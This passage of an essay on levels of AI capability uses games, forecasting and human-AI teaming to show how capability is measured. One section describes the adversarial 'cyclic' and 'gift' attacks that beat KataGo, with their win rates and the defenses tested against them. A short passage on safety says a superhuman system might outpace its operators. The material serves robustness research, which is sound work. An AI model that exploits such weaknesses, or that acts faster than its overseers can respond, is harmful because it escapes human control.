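The main evidence for shock in Go is that masters revised their estimates of their distance from perfect play after facing AlphaGo. But not all masters had thought they were close to it before. A contributor to the *Code Name* thread recalls Go Seigen, one of the great players of the twentieth century, saying that against God he would be uncertain of the result with a two-stone handicap, fairly sure of winning with three stones, and willing to bet his life with four. If the recollection is accurate, at least one master already suspected a gap of two or three stones.

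Chess players seem less mystified by Leela. In Jerusalem, complex tactics decided the 18 games it won playing without a rook, but Kaufman thought master-level players could usually spot such tactics if they had enough time. Its opponents lost because the positions stayed complicated and they eventually missed something. Professionals can also learn from programs that beat them. Go Magic describes AI as a major influence on Shin's play.

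### Where the measures disagree

Arithmetic is the task where computers are faster than humans by the largest margin, but anyone who has learned long multiplication knows how a phone gets its answer.

The mismatch is different in Go. The AI is almost certain to win an even game, which suggests a huge margin. But the gap looks modest when measured in handicap stones, since Shin needed two, worth about 17 points on a board with 361 places to play. Both can be true if a small lead is enough to decide a game between strong players.

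A chess program's results at odds can even get worse as its ordinary rating rises. A longer search normally makes a program stronger, but in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2025), a forum discussion, Kaufman explains that each handicap has a best search length. If Leela is a piece down and searches too far ahead, it rates every move as losing and picks the one that would hold out longest against a perfect opponent. With a shorter search, it will still try moves that a person might answer wrongly. The team used about 20,000 positions per move at knight odds and only 800 at queen odds. They don't know the exact optimum. Tests against programs imitating grandmasters favored 15,000 positions, but 30,000 later seemed to work better against real people.

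Handicap matches therefore measure both how well a program plays and how well it exploits human mistakes. Leela's results improved by the equivalent of about 280 Elo points in the nine months between the Navara and Liang matches, although both matches were short and they used different mixes of time controls. Most of that gain came from learning to play a piece down, a skill that an ordinary rating does not measure.

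### Predicting the winner but not the moves

People can usually predict that a much better player will win, but they can't predict all of its moves. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* names this after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, whose editor rejected a proposed story about a person with amplified intelligence because nobody could write it.

If you could predict every move Deep Blue would make, you could play those moves yourself and be as good as Deep Blue. So if you are a weaker player, you can't predict them all. You can still predict that it will try to win and will probably succeed.

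A thought experiment shows that these are separate beliefs. Before each of Deep Blue's turns, you assign a probability to every move it might make. A second program, RandomBlue, chooses its moves at random using your probabilities. Your forecast for the next move is the same for both programs, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue.

You should also react differently to a surprising move from each program. Suppose you expect move *x* and see an unlikely move *z* instead. If Deep Blue played it, the program must have rated *z* above every other move, so *z* is probably better than you thought and your position is worse. If RandomBlue played it, the program picked at random a move that you had good reason to dismiss, so you should expect to win sooner.

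Even in a game whose rules are fully known, a surprising move from a better player is evidence about consequences you had missed. The rules fix the consequences of every move, but nobody can work them all out. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, from If Anyone Builds It, explains this using the chess program Stockfish 17.

Go professionals reason this way. According to 羊城晚报, when an AI starts a fight or leaves a threatened group of stones undefended, its opponent can be almost sure it has an answer ready. Human players therefore try to avoid fights and protect the lead their handicap gives them.

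A commenter on Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* asks whether someone could predict Deep Blue's moves by doing its calculations on paper. In principle they could, but they would be running Deep Blue very slowly, and the game would be over long before they finished. The argument rules out only perfect prediction, and even a beginner can often guess that a program will recapture when its opponent takes its queen.

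Surprising moves don't prove that a system is superhuman, either. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out that a weaker AI could also surprise people by searching a part of the domain that they find difficult.

### Safety and winning from behind

On AI safety, Arbital concludes that the operators of a superhuman system should not expect to foresee every strategy it might use. They should also consider that the system might manage tasks that are possible in principle but beyond people. Arbital adds that a strongly superhuman system might act faster than people can react, or win from a much worse starting position.

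In an extreme case, people might not recognize a winning strategy even if they saw it in advance. *Cognitive uncontainability* gives the example of showing a sketch of an air conditioner to someone in the eleventh century who wants to cool a house. They would understand running cool river water over nearby surfaces, but they wouldn't know the physics that makes the air conditioner work.

The odds matches are good evidence that skill can make up for a bad start. At the Jerusalem event, even with an extra rook, no one won with less than 97% accuracy, as measured by a strong chess program. Some players lost despite scoring over 90%.

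But the matches also show how people can hold on to an advantage. The Jerusalem winners simplified their positions into endgames they could win. Shin chose a long, well-studied opening sequence to fill part of the board and leave KataGo less room to catch up. Shin and the Jerusalem winners all had plenty of time. An AI that acted faster than its operators could react would remove that protection, making the contest more like blitz.

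Leela's results may also overstate how well a new system could do when starting at a disadvantage. Leela's developers trained networks for these handicaps and adjusted its openings after seeing what worked against people. The odds programs had also played more than a million games by December 2025. An AI trying to overcome a disadvantage outside a game might have no such practice.

### Superhuman ability outside games

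Outside games, the standard for calling a system superhuman is often unclear. The forum post that discussed CheXNet, the X-ray program, also considers persuasion. In one experiment, language models did better than most people at changing users' minds on the Reddit forum r/changemyview. That doesn't settle whether they are superhuman at persuasion. A message that works on a stranger who has volunteered to hear counterarguments may fail on a hostile colleague, and the change of mind may not last a week.

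Even some games are hard to classify. The post originally listed StarCraft II and Dota 2 among the games in which AI was superhuman, but both were removed after a reader's correction. OpenAI's Dota system had beaten a top professional team, but only with a restricted choice of characters.

The post suggests asking narrower questions. For diagnosis, someone could ask whether a program finds more cases of pneumonia than the best of 50 radiologists on the same X-rays, with the same number of false alarms. The tester could make this harder for the program by giving only the doctors each patient's history. *We're Finding Out What Humans are Bad At* suggests a similar test for exams, in which an AI counts as superhuman if no person on Earth could beat its score, even after careful preparation. Few adults outside Canada can name the leaders of all ten provinces, but doing so wouldn't count as superhuman.

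A narrow, measurable question may differ from the one people wanted answered. In the comments, the post's author prefers asking when an AI-written book will first become a New York Times bestseller to asking when a "human-level novelist" will exist. The first question has a checkable answer, but the author concedes that social forces could keep a book off the list however well an AI wrote it. Another commenter defends the broad term for hypothetical cases in which the answer would be obvious. That use of "superhuman" is fair, but it doesn't help much with a borderline system like CheXNet.

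## Efficient: when human advice no longer helps

An AI system can beat every human at a task and still make mistakes that a human could have pointed out. Efficiency, the next level on Arbital's scale, rules out such mistakes. In Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, Yudkowsky defines an agent as efficient relative to you, within a domain, if it never makes a real error that you can systematically predict.

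"You" can be one person, a profession or all of humanity, and a system may be efficient relative to some of these but not others. An ordinary chess player should treat a modern chess program as efficient because they will never recognize one of its moves as a mistake, though a grandmaster with hours to study the position might.

### Errors in estimates and errors in plans

Epistemic efficiency concerns estimates. A system has it relative to you if you can't predict which way its estimates will be wrong. Let *x* be the true value, *e* the system's estimate and *K* everything else you know. The condition is

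E[*x* | *e*, *K*] = *e*

In words, once you have seen the estimate, your best guess is the same number. The estimate may still be far off, as long as you can't tell whether it is too high or too low.

Yudkowsky's example is estimating the number of hydrogen atoms in a star. We shouldn't expect even a superintelligence to know the exact number. But if you can predict that it will overestimate by 10%, you can improve its estimate by dividing it by 1.1, so it is not efficient relative to you. A system that could follow your reasoning would have made the correction itself.

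Suppose the true value is 100, and the system's estimates average 110 with a standard deviation of 5.5. Its typical (root-mean-square) error is √(10² + 5.5²), or about 11.4. If you divide each estimate by 1.1, they average 100 with a standard deviation of 5, so the typical error falls to 5. Even if your own guesses were off by 40, making the system a far better estimator than you, you could cut its error by more than half.

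A system is instrumentally efficient relative to you in a domain if its strategy always does at least as well, by its own preferences, as the best strategy you can think of. Yudkowsky illustrates this with an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. Someone predicts that it will follow plan X, but you think of plan Y, which you expect to make more paperclips. If the AI is efficient relative to you, you should expect it not to follow X. You can't conclude that it will follow Y, because it may have found something better than both. If it does follow X, either Y had a flaw you missed or X works better than you thought.

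A commenter on the page decided that Google Maps was not yet instrumentally efficient at driving directions. The commenter guessed that when its directions look stupid, there is about a 40% chance that they really are.

### The comparison with markets

Yudkowsky compares epistemic efficiency to short-term prices in heavily traded markets. If many traders could foresee that a share would rise 10% next month, they would buy it now and push the price up immediately. So he thinks anyone who believes they can reliably predict 10% monthly changes in S&P 500 companies' share prices is mistaken. Prices can still be badly wrong, and sometimes correct sharply, but people can't reliably predict the corrections. He would be just as skeptical of someone who claimed to know better than an efficient AI.

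The comparison assumes that traders use only public information, since someone who has seen a company's unpublished accounts may well predict its share price. An AI can also lack information that you have. If you have looked under a cup and the AI hasn't, you can predict its errors about what is there, however intelligent it is.

Markets also have no equivalent of instrumental efficiency, because prices are estimates, not plans. Nobody knows how to pay a market to design a thorium reactor and be confident that no person could suggest a better design.

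### Comparing the AI alone with the AI plus a person

The definition suggests comparing the AI's score alone, *a*, with its score when a human advises it, *t*. If *t* is reliably higher than *a*, the adviser supplied something the AI lacked, so the AI is not efficient relative to that adviser.

If *t* is no higher than *a*, the result is harder to interpret. The adviser may have had nothing to add, or may have corrected some of the AI's errors but overruled it just as often when it was right.

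Many experiments instead compare the team with the person alone, which can't test efficiency. A weak chess player who copies a strong program's moves will play far better than before while adding nothing to the program's play. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, call an improvement on the person alone "human augmentation" and reserve "synergy" for a team that beats both the person and the AI. Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026), in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, draw the same distinction for chess. They mapped 84 groups of chess studies from 2023 to 2026 and found that collaboration between people and AI was one of the less explored topics.

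### Chess with a human partner

Human advice once helped chess programs that were already superhuman. In "freestyle" tournaments between 2005 and 2008, teams of people and programs did better than the best humans or the best programs playing alone, according to *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh, 2024). Players on these teams reported that they had learned where their own judgment was better than the program's.

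Shoresh also paired Leela with Maia, a program that imitates human play, and found a high potential for synergy. A network trained to recognize which partner had the advantage did so better than a chess expert. But the study shows how much a team could gain in principle by choosing well between the two, and Maia is only a stand-in for a person.

Correspondence chess gives people more time to contribute, and its rules allow them to use programs. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023), Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd world championship, describes how the human contribution shrank. In 2017 he beat the reigning Russian correspondence champion with a new twelfth move he had prepared before the game. A shallow computer search showed the move losing a piece. Edwards found the idea himself and then confirmed it by computer. A month later the former world champion Viswanathan Anand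 reached the same position and played a different move.

Arbital dates efficient chess to about 2016, but Edwards's win suggests that this is too early for a correspondence master with plenty of time. Edwards thinks the big change came with stronger programs built around neural networks. Hans Berliner won the fifth correspondence world championship with 12 more wins than losses. Edwards won the 32nd with only two more, and one of his wins came from an opponent's clerical error. In some strong events, every game is now drawn.

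Edwards thought that people's main remaining hope was slow maneuvering in positions with a fixed pawn structure. He tried this in the world final with a four-step plan to force his opponent's pawn forward. After 37 moves the pawn had advanced only one square and was still two short of his goal. He believed he could force the next step, but it would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or pawn move, which is enough for a draw under the rules. He changed plans, and the game was drawn.

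The lack of wins could mean that people no longer add anything to their programs. It could also mean that the programs already draw against almost anyone, so a better move no longer changes the result. The tournaments can't distinguish between these explanations, because assisted players only play each other, never a program playing alone.

### Experiments outside chess

Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 meta-analysis includes that missing comparison. They combined 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They reported the results as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of individual scores, with a small correction for sample size.

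Teams of people and AI beat people working alone by 0.64 on average, but scored 0.23 below whichever partner was better alone. When people were better than the AI, teams beat people alone by 0.46, but when the AI was better, adding a person lowered the score by an average of 0.54.

Two tasks from one set of experiments show the difference:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
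| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying bird images | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. The bird classifier was not efficient relative to its human partners.

The hotel reviews are less clear. The AI got 27% of them wrong. If people were equally accurate on all the reviews, they would have judged 55% of those correctly, so a team that always knew whom to trust would have scored about 88%. But the same team with a coin in place of the person would have scored 86.5%, because a coin is right half the time. A person who is right where the AI is wrong helps only if someone can tell in advance which cases those are, which is why the definition of efficiency refers to errors you can systematically predict.

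People may need practice to learn this. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalyzes the papers behind the 2024 study and finds that most experiments lacked features that help people learn, such as telling them whether their answers were right. The evidence tentatively suggests that synergy was higher in the experiments that gave this feedback. Synergy was positive when people got feedback as well as the AI's explanations, and negative when they got explanations without feedback. These comparisons are between different experiments, so something other than feedback may explain the differences. Experienced advisers might still find errors that most participants missed.

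The older experiments mostly tested AI systems that predate today's language models. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI and found a similar pattern across 420 papers. Teams beat people alone by 0.53 but fell 0.35 short of the better partner alone. Without the outlying experiments, the shortfall was 0.20. Teams did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task.

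Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons in the new analysis included the AI alone, so most of this research still can't test efficiency. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed work, so many of the models in it are probably well behind current ones.

### The 2026 hurricane season

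Hurricane forecasting, where experts work with real stakes, can test whether human advice still helps. Forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center study the output of many computer models before they issue an official forecast, so the forecast combines human and machine work. It can be compared with the forecast that Google DeepMind's model makes alone.

DeepMind's AI model has predicted where storms will go more accurately than the official forecasts. Michael Lowry, a hurricane specialist, reported in Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) that its track forecasts for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific up to September 6 beat the official ones by as much as 30% at five days. DeepMind's model also came first in the 2025 Atlantic season, with the official forecast second, according to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the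 hurricane forecast game* (2026).

The center's forecasters, however, knowingly give up some accuracy to keep forecasts steady, because it is hard to plan an evacuation around a forecast that swings back and forth every six hours. When Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's model had the lowest track error overall, but its forecasts jumped around before settling on an eastward shift. The official forecast moved steadily east, and James Franklin, a former branch chief at the center who compiled the figures, thought it reached the right track sooner. A scoring rule that rewarded steadiness might therefore favor the human forecasters.

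DeepMind's advantage also disappears for storm strength, where it did only about as well as the official forecast. Both did worse than a method that combines the best models and corrects their biases as the season goes on. A forecaster using that method could improve on DeepMind's strength forecasts, so DeepMind's model is not efficient at predicting strength.

The European Centre's AI model badly underestimated how strong storms would become, a bias much like the one in Yudkowsky's example. In August 2026 its developers introduced a simple correction, which cut the error to a third when they tested it on the 2025 season. Before the correction, anyone who knew about the bias could have improved the forecasts by raising the predicted strength.

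Human forecasters can still help to build a model even if they can no longer improve its individual forecasts. Google DeepMind (2026) reports that its model's three-day forecasts are as good as earlier models' two-day ones, and the center's experts worked with the company on the research.

### Attacks on KataGo

KataGo shows that a system can be far better than people without being efficient. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs to beat a fixed version of KataGo. The programs could run KataGo's neural network on any position but couldn't see its weights.

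One attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo when KataGo played without search, choosing moves without looking ahead. The attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the computer scoring rules. The researchers stopped this attack completely with a rule against early passing.

They then trained another attacker against the patched version, and this attacker found what they call the cyclic attack. The attacker sets up a small group of stones and gets KataGo to surround it, so that KataGo's stones form a ring. The attacker then surrounds and captures the ring. For most of the game KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

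Looking further ahead helps KataGo, but the attacker still wins most games, even though it plays Go badly enough to lose to human amateurs. Researchers measure KataGo's search in visits, roughly the number of positions it examines before each move. At 4,096 visits, which already makes KataGo much stronger than the best humans, the attacker won 97% of 1,000 games. At 10 million visits, which can take over an hour per move on an expensive home computer, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games.

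People can use the method too. Kellin Pelrine, a member of the research team and a Go expert, studied the attacker's games and then played without computer help. He won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program, then the strongest available on the Go server KGS. He also won after giving it a nine-stone handicap. By comparison, Shin Jin-seo needed two stones in his own favor against a later KataGo. Other people have used the cyclic attack to beat several other Go programs.

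KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by adding cyclic positions to its training. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but after more training it won 47% of its games against the new version at 4,096 visits. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this defense. They also tested two other defenses, putting KataGo through nine rounds of training against new attackers and building a Go program around a transformer, a different type of neural network. The table also includes a result at a higher search level from *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the study by the research group FAR.AI.

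| Program | Attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Cyclic | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer program | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly lets its opponent capture two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from recapturing. A game record on *Adversarial policies in Go* shows that Pelrine also beat the December 2023 network this way, but only when it played with almost no search.

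The defenses did make attacks harder. A new attacker won 81% of its games against the nine-round version at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues thought training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work.

The published attacks only cover KataGo's networks up to May 2024. In the summer of 2026, KataGo gained stronger networks based on transformers, which misread complicated fights less often, according to AI Sensei's *Transformers are here*. These networks may be harder to attack, but the switch to transformers is not enough reason to think so, because Tseng and colleagues' transformer program also lost to the cyclic attack.

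KataGo is not efficient even relative to beginners. Tseng and colleagues note that people can easily teach a novice to defend against the cyclic attack. So a novice who watched for threatened rings could give KataGo useful advice against an opponent using that attack. In ordinary games the advice would rarely matter, because few opponents would try it.

The forum post *At what point is Ai judged to have "superhuman performance"* proposes a separate stage for systems like this, which win normal games but lose to people who have learned to exploit them. A commenter adds that if an opponent can steer the game toward a system's rare failures, where those failures occur matters more than how many there are.

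KataGo came out in 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals played against it or used it to analyze their games. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody exploited these weaknesses before their study. People's failure so far to find a predictable error in a system is therefore weak evidence that it has none.

### Must a superintelligence be efficient at every task?

In the discussion below Yudkowsky's page, one reply says that a program that isn't efficient at chess must not even be able to play superhuman chess. KataGo is a counterexample from Go. Another commenter offers a more careful argument about superintelligence, with two premises:

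1. An AI will not knowingly be biased. If it knew about a bias, it would correct it.
2. A superintelligence is by definition better than humans at predicting the errors that remain in its own predictions.

If people could predict an error by a superintelligence, the superintelligence could predict it too (premise 2) and would already have corrected it (premise 1). So there can be no such error, and the superintelligence is efficient at every task.

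The premise about known bias is plausible when accuracy is the only goal and corrections take no extra time or effort. But it can fail when there are other goals. Forecasters at the National Hurricane Center, for example, knowingly accept some extra error to keep their forecasts steady. An AI might also accept extra error to save time, or because its training rewarded cautious answers. Some of these systems can still meet the definition if we judge their choices by their own preferences, but someone using their published estimates could still improve them.

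A bigger problem with the premise about predicting errors is that it guarantees the AI only a better overall score than people, while the argument needs the AI to foresee every error that people can. An AI might foresee 99 errors out of 100 while people foresee 60, including the one the AI missed. KataGo evaluates ordinary positions far better than people do, yet it can put its chance of winning above 99% when an amateur can see that its ring of stones is in danger.

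A defender could reply that a superintelligence is better than people at every task, and that predicting errors about rings of stones counts as a task. If tasks are defined that narrowly, the premise holds. But then the definition already requires the AI to foresee every error that people can foresee, which is most of what the argument was supposed to prove.

The argument also covers only estimates. If a person thinks of a plan that never occurred to the AI, the AI may have no estimate of it to correct. Instrumental efficiency therefore also requires the AI to be able to search at least as wide a range of strategies as people can, an assumption Yudkowsky states on the page.

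We can still reasonably expect a sufficiently capable system to be efficient, because it could remove errors that people could point out and would usually have a reason to. But this doesn't guarantee that it has removed all of them.

### Why corporations are not efficient

Yudkowsky disagrees with people who call corporations superintelligences for doing things that no individual could, since outsiders can often see a corporation's mistakes. Even if a company only aims to maximize future profits, nobody would dismiss out of hand a claim that it could do 10% better by changing course. Share prices often jump when a company fires its chief executive or abandons a policy that many investors had considered a mistake for years.

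Such mistakes can last because the people who notice them can't profit from correcting them. A trader who thinks a share is underpriced can buy it, which pushes the price toward the right level. If the trader thinks the company has a bad chief executive, they can sell the shares, but that doesn't remove the executive. So the share price may be an efficient estimate of the value of a badly run company.

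Yudkowsky adds that standard economic theory doesn't predict that corporations will be efficient. If they were, anyone could get the best nuclear plant design people could imagine by writing a good enough contract with a corporation. Most companies don't even run internal prediction markets, in which employees bet on outcomes such as whether a product will ship on time.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano objected that efficiency is rarely necessary for the effects people care about, so a corporation can be powerful or hard to control without being efficient. But corporations still differ, as Yudkowsky observed, from the efficient systems he has in mind. Employees who spot a flaw in their company's plan are often right, but if an efficient system's plan seems flawed to someone, they should assume they have missed something.

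## Optimal: when no better performance is possible

An AI system is optimal in a domain when its score equals the ceiling, *a* = *c*. To establish this, someone has to prove that no agent could score higher and show that the system reaches that limit. A record of wins isn't enough, because an unbeaten program may not have met a strong enough opponent.

Proving what performance is optimal for Rubik's Cube took 15 years. Suppose we score a solver by the number of moves it needs from the hardest starting position, counting any turn of one face as one move. In 1995 Michael Reid proved that one position, the "superflip", takes 20 moves, so no solver can score lower than 20. The best proven upper bound at the time was 29 moves. *God's Number is 20*, by Rokicki, Kociemba and colleagues, lists the results that lowered it to 28 in 2005, 22 in 2008 and 20 in July 2010, matching Reid's lower bound.

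The limit depends on the scoring rule. It rises to 26 if a half turn counts as two moves, according to *God's Number is 26 in the Quarter-Turn Metric*. Only the hardest positions need the maximum number of moves. If a half turn counts as one move, a solver that always used 20 moves would have the best possible worst case but would waste moves on any position that needs fewer.

### Working backward from the end of a game

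In a two-player game, your best possible score also depends on your opponent. The usual assumption is that the opponent plays perfectly. Suppose you move left or right, your opponent makes the reply that gives you the lowest score, and the game ends.

| Your move | Opponent's reply | Your score |
|---|---|---|
| Left | A | 3 |
| Left | B | 8 |
| Right | C | 2 |
| Right | D | 20 |

You can find the best move by starting with the last decision. If you go left, your opponent will choose A, so left is worth 3. If you go right, they will choose C, so right is worth 2. Left is therefore your best move, and the game is worth 3 to you. The 20 makes no difference, because a perfect opponent would never let you have it.

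This method is backward induction, and the 3 is the game's minimax value. The same rules give the value *V* of any position in a longer game:

- If the game is over, *V* is your score.
- If it is your turn, *V* is the highest value among the positions you can move to.
- If it is your opponent's turn, *V* is the lowest value among the positions they can move to.

In games without draws, a position is a win for the player to move if at least one move leaves the opponent in a lost position, and a loss if every move leaves the opponent in a won position (*Massively Parallel Proof-Number Search for Impartial Games and Beyond*, 2025).

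A program can often skip part of the tree by using a method called alpha-beta search. In the example, once you know that left is worth 3 and that reply C would limit you to 2, you can reject right without looking at D. If each player has *b* possible moves and the game lasts *d* turns, the full tree has *b*<sup>*d*</sup> endings, but alpha-beta search needs to examine only about *b*<sup>*d*/2</sup> if it always tries the best moves first. With ten moves per turn and ten turns, that reduces ten billion endings to about 100,000.

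In *Checkers Is Solved*, Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues (2007) used the same reasoning on a much larger scale. For one of Black's opening moves, they proved that a particular reply by White leads to a draw. They then showed that White's six other replies each give Black at least a draw, so White can't do better than a draw against that opening move. Finally, they showed that none of Black's other opening moves wins, so the whole game is a draw.

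### Ultra-weak, weak and strong solutions

Researchers distinguish solved games by how much they know about perfect play:

- **Ultra-weakly solved:** they know the result of perfect play but may not know how to achieve it.
- **Weakly solved:** they also have a strategy that guarantees this result from the start of the game, against any opponent.
- **Strongly solved:** they can find the result and the best move in every position that can arise.

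In the board game Hex, we can know who wins under optimal play without knowing how to win. Hex can't end in a draw, and an extra stone never hurts the player who owns it. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could place a stone anywhere and then follow that strategy as if playing second. The players can't both win, so the second player has no winning strategy and the first player must have one. This argument doesn't provide the strategy, and nobody knows one for large boards.

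A weak solution that guarantees a draw can still miss a win after the opponent blunders. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that their checkers proof may not show how to punish a losing mistake. Arbital's scale lists checkers as optimal from 2007, which is right if players are scored on the result they can guarantee. But a program that only follows the proof might not be optimal if it is scored on its average points against people who make mistakes.

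*Semi-Strongly Solved* (Takizawa, 2024) proposes an intermediate standard, under which a program must play perfectly in every position that can arise when it plays perfectly and its opponent makes any legal moves. Takizawa met this standard for Othello on a 6×6 board. The search covered about 43 billion positions, 32 times as many as a weak solution needed, but the finished program needs to store only 97 million. An attempt to list every position that could arise ran out of storage after 4.5 trillion positions.

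### Which games have been solved

| Game | Year | Result | Solution | Main method | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | 1988 | First player wins | Weak, later strong | Strategic rules, later search | At most about 10^14 positions |
| Checkers | 2007 | Draw | Weak | Search from both ends | 5 × 10^20 positions |
| Rubik's Cube | 2010 | 20 moves always suffice | Worst case known | Search of all positions in batches | 4.3 × 10^19 positions |
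| Heads-up limit hold'em poker | 2015 | Dealer wins on average | Weak, nearly exact | Repeated self-play | 3.2 × 10^14 decision points |
| Chess with up to 7 pieces | 2018 | Known for each position | Strong | Working backward | 4.2 × 10^14 positions |
| Othello | 2023 | Draw | Weak | Alpha-beta search | About 10^28 positions |

James Allen and Victor Allis independently solved Connect Four in 1988. Böck (2025), in *Strongly Solving 7 × 6 Connect-Four on Consumer Grade Hardware*, has since computed a complete 89.6-gigabyte look-up table in 47 hours on a single processor core. The first player can force a win by starting in the center, and the second player can delay defeat until the 41st move, counting both sides' moves.

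For checkers, Schaeffer and colleagues first worked backward from the end of the game, computing the result of all 39 trillion positions with ten or fewer pieces. They then searched forward from the start until every line of play they needed to check reached a position in this database. The project began in 1989 and stopped in 1996 because the problem was still too hard. When it restarted in 2001, computers took a month to repeat a calculation that had taken seven years.

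Othello required a different method, which Takizawa (2023) describes in *Othello is Solved*. He chose 2,587 early positions and predicted their results so that, if every prediction was right, the game had to be a draw. He then solved about 1.5 billion later positions, each with 36 empty squares, and found that every prediction was right. The computers examined about 1.5 × 10^18 positions, a tiny fraction of all possible positions.

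Chess endgame tables cover every position with a limited number of pieces, counting the kings. The Lichess announcement *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*, posted by revoof, describes the first free complete set for seven pieces. A commenter in the forum thread of the same name gives the total as 423,836,835,667,331 positions. In February 2026 Lichess released *Op1*, a partial set of 63 tebibytes for eight pieces.

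Most of the games solved since 2025 are small. *Collapsi is strongly solved* (2025) solves all 15,765,750 deals of a recent card game in 92 minutes of computing. *Strongly Solving 2048 4x3* (2025) solves the number puzzle 2048 on a smaller board than usual. *Solving Go under Positional Superko* (2026) solves more small Go boards under a rule that forbids recreating any earlier position. On the 4×7 board, this rule changes the result of perfect play.

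A proof for even a 6×6 Go board is still not feasible under that rule, because the size of the proof grows about tenfold for every two or three points added to the board. If that rate continued, a proof for the full 19×19 board would be more than 10^100 times as large as those for the small boards.

An optimal player can still lose. The second player in Connect Four will lose to a perfect first player, however well they play.

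### Nearly perfect poker

Backward induction doesn't work directly in poker, because players can't see each other's cards. A good strategy also has to be partly random, or opponents could work out the hidden cards from the bets. In *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved*, Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2015) dealt with both problems for a two-player game with fixed bet sizes. Their program, Cepheus, learned by playing against itself.

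At each decision, the method keeps a running total of "regret" for every action. *A Survey on Game Theory Optimal Poker* (2024) explains regret as how much more an action would have won than the one taken. Actions with more regret become more likely in the next round. The method resets negative totals to zero, so an action that once looked bad can come back quickly if it becomes useful. The computation took 68.5 days on a cluster of 200 machines.

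The result is slightly imperfect. Its exploitability, the average amount it loses to the opponent best able to beat it, is 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per game. The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets, and each deal counts as a game. In their 2017 account, Bowling and colleagues consider this small enough because even a lifetime of perfect exploitation would not reliably show that Cepheus is beatable. Someone who played 200 games an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years would play about 61 million games. Results in a single game have a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds, so the lifetime average has a standard error of 5/√61,000,000, or 0.64 thousandths of a big blind. At 95% confidence, the player could detect an edge only above 1.64 times that, about 1.05 thousandths, which is larger than Cepheus's exploitability.

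No-limit poker, where players choose how much to bet, is far larger than limit poker. *Solving zero-sum extensive-form games with arbitrary payoff uncertainty models* (2019) puts the two-player game at more than 10^160 decision points. Programs have beaten professionals at it, so they are superhuman, but they are not known to be optimal because no one has solved the game.

### How close chess programs are to perfect play

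Nobody knows how far the best chess programs are from perfect play, because chess has not been solved. Most players assume that perfect play by both sides ends in a draw, but they can't prove it.

Endgame tables allow a partial test of whether a chess engine plays optimally. In early 2026 a contributor to the forum thread *Tablebase suggestion* reported 50,000 fast games between two copies of Stockfish, only one of which could consult six-piece tables. The copy without them scored 49.82%, a deficit of 1.26 Elo points with a margin of error of 1.46. Perfect knowledge of these endings made little or no difference to the results. Stockfish may play them almost perfectly, or its remaining errors may rarely change who wins. The test does not measure errors made earlier in the game, when the board has too many pieces for any table.

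The drawn correspondence games described in the previous section also fit the idea that programs are close to perfect, at least in avoiding defeat. But two programs can also draw because they misjudge the same positions. *Gardner's Minichess Variant is solved* (2013) proves that chess on a 5×5 board is a draw, and its analysis found positions that Stockfish, adapted to the small board, had misjudged. Stockfish has improved a great deal since then.

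Elo ratings could make a real gap look negligible. Suppose a perfect player beat Stockfish once in a hundred games and drew the rest. It would average 0.505 per game, which corresponds to an Elo lead of only 400 × log<sub>10</sub>(0.505/0.495), or about 3.5 points.

### Perfect opponents and actual opponents

Perfect play guarantees the best result against the toughest opponent, but it may not win the most against the opponents a player meets in practice. In the small game above, left is the minimax choice. If the opponent picks the wrong reply with probability *q*, left earns 3 + 5*q* on average and right earns 2 + 18*q*, so right is better when *q* exceeds 1/13 (about 8%).

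Rock-paper-scissors is an extreme case. If you choose each option a third of the time at random, neither you nor your opponent can gain an edge. Suppose your opponent plays rock half the time and the other two a quarter of the time each. If you always play paper, you win half the games and lose a quarter, for an average gain of 0.25 per game. But an opponent who notices can then play scissors and win every time.

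Optimal performance can mean either the best result a player can guarantee against every opponent or the best average result against a particular group of opponents. The second is never lower than the first, and reaching it requires knowing something about the group.

The difference can be large in poker. Bowling and colleagues compared how much older programs lost to Cepheus with how much they would lose to an opponent designed to exploit them. The figures are in thousandths of a big blind per game.

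| Program | Loss to the best exploiter | Loss to Cepheus |
|---|---|---|
| Polaris, 2008 | 235 | 22.2 |
| Hyperborean, 2009 | 441 | 18.9 |
| CFR-BR, 2012 | 37 | 9.2 |

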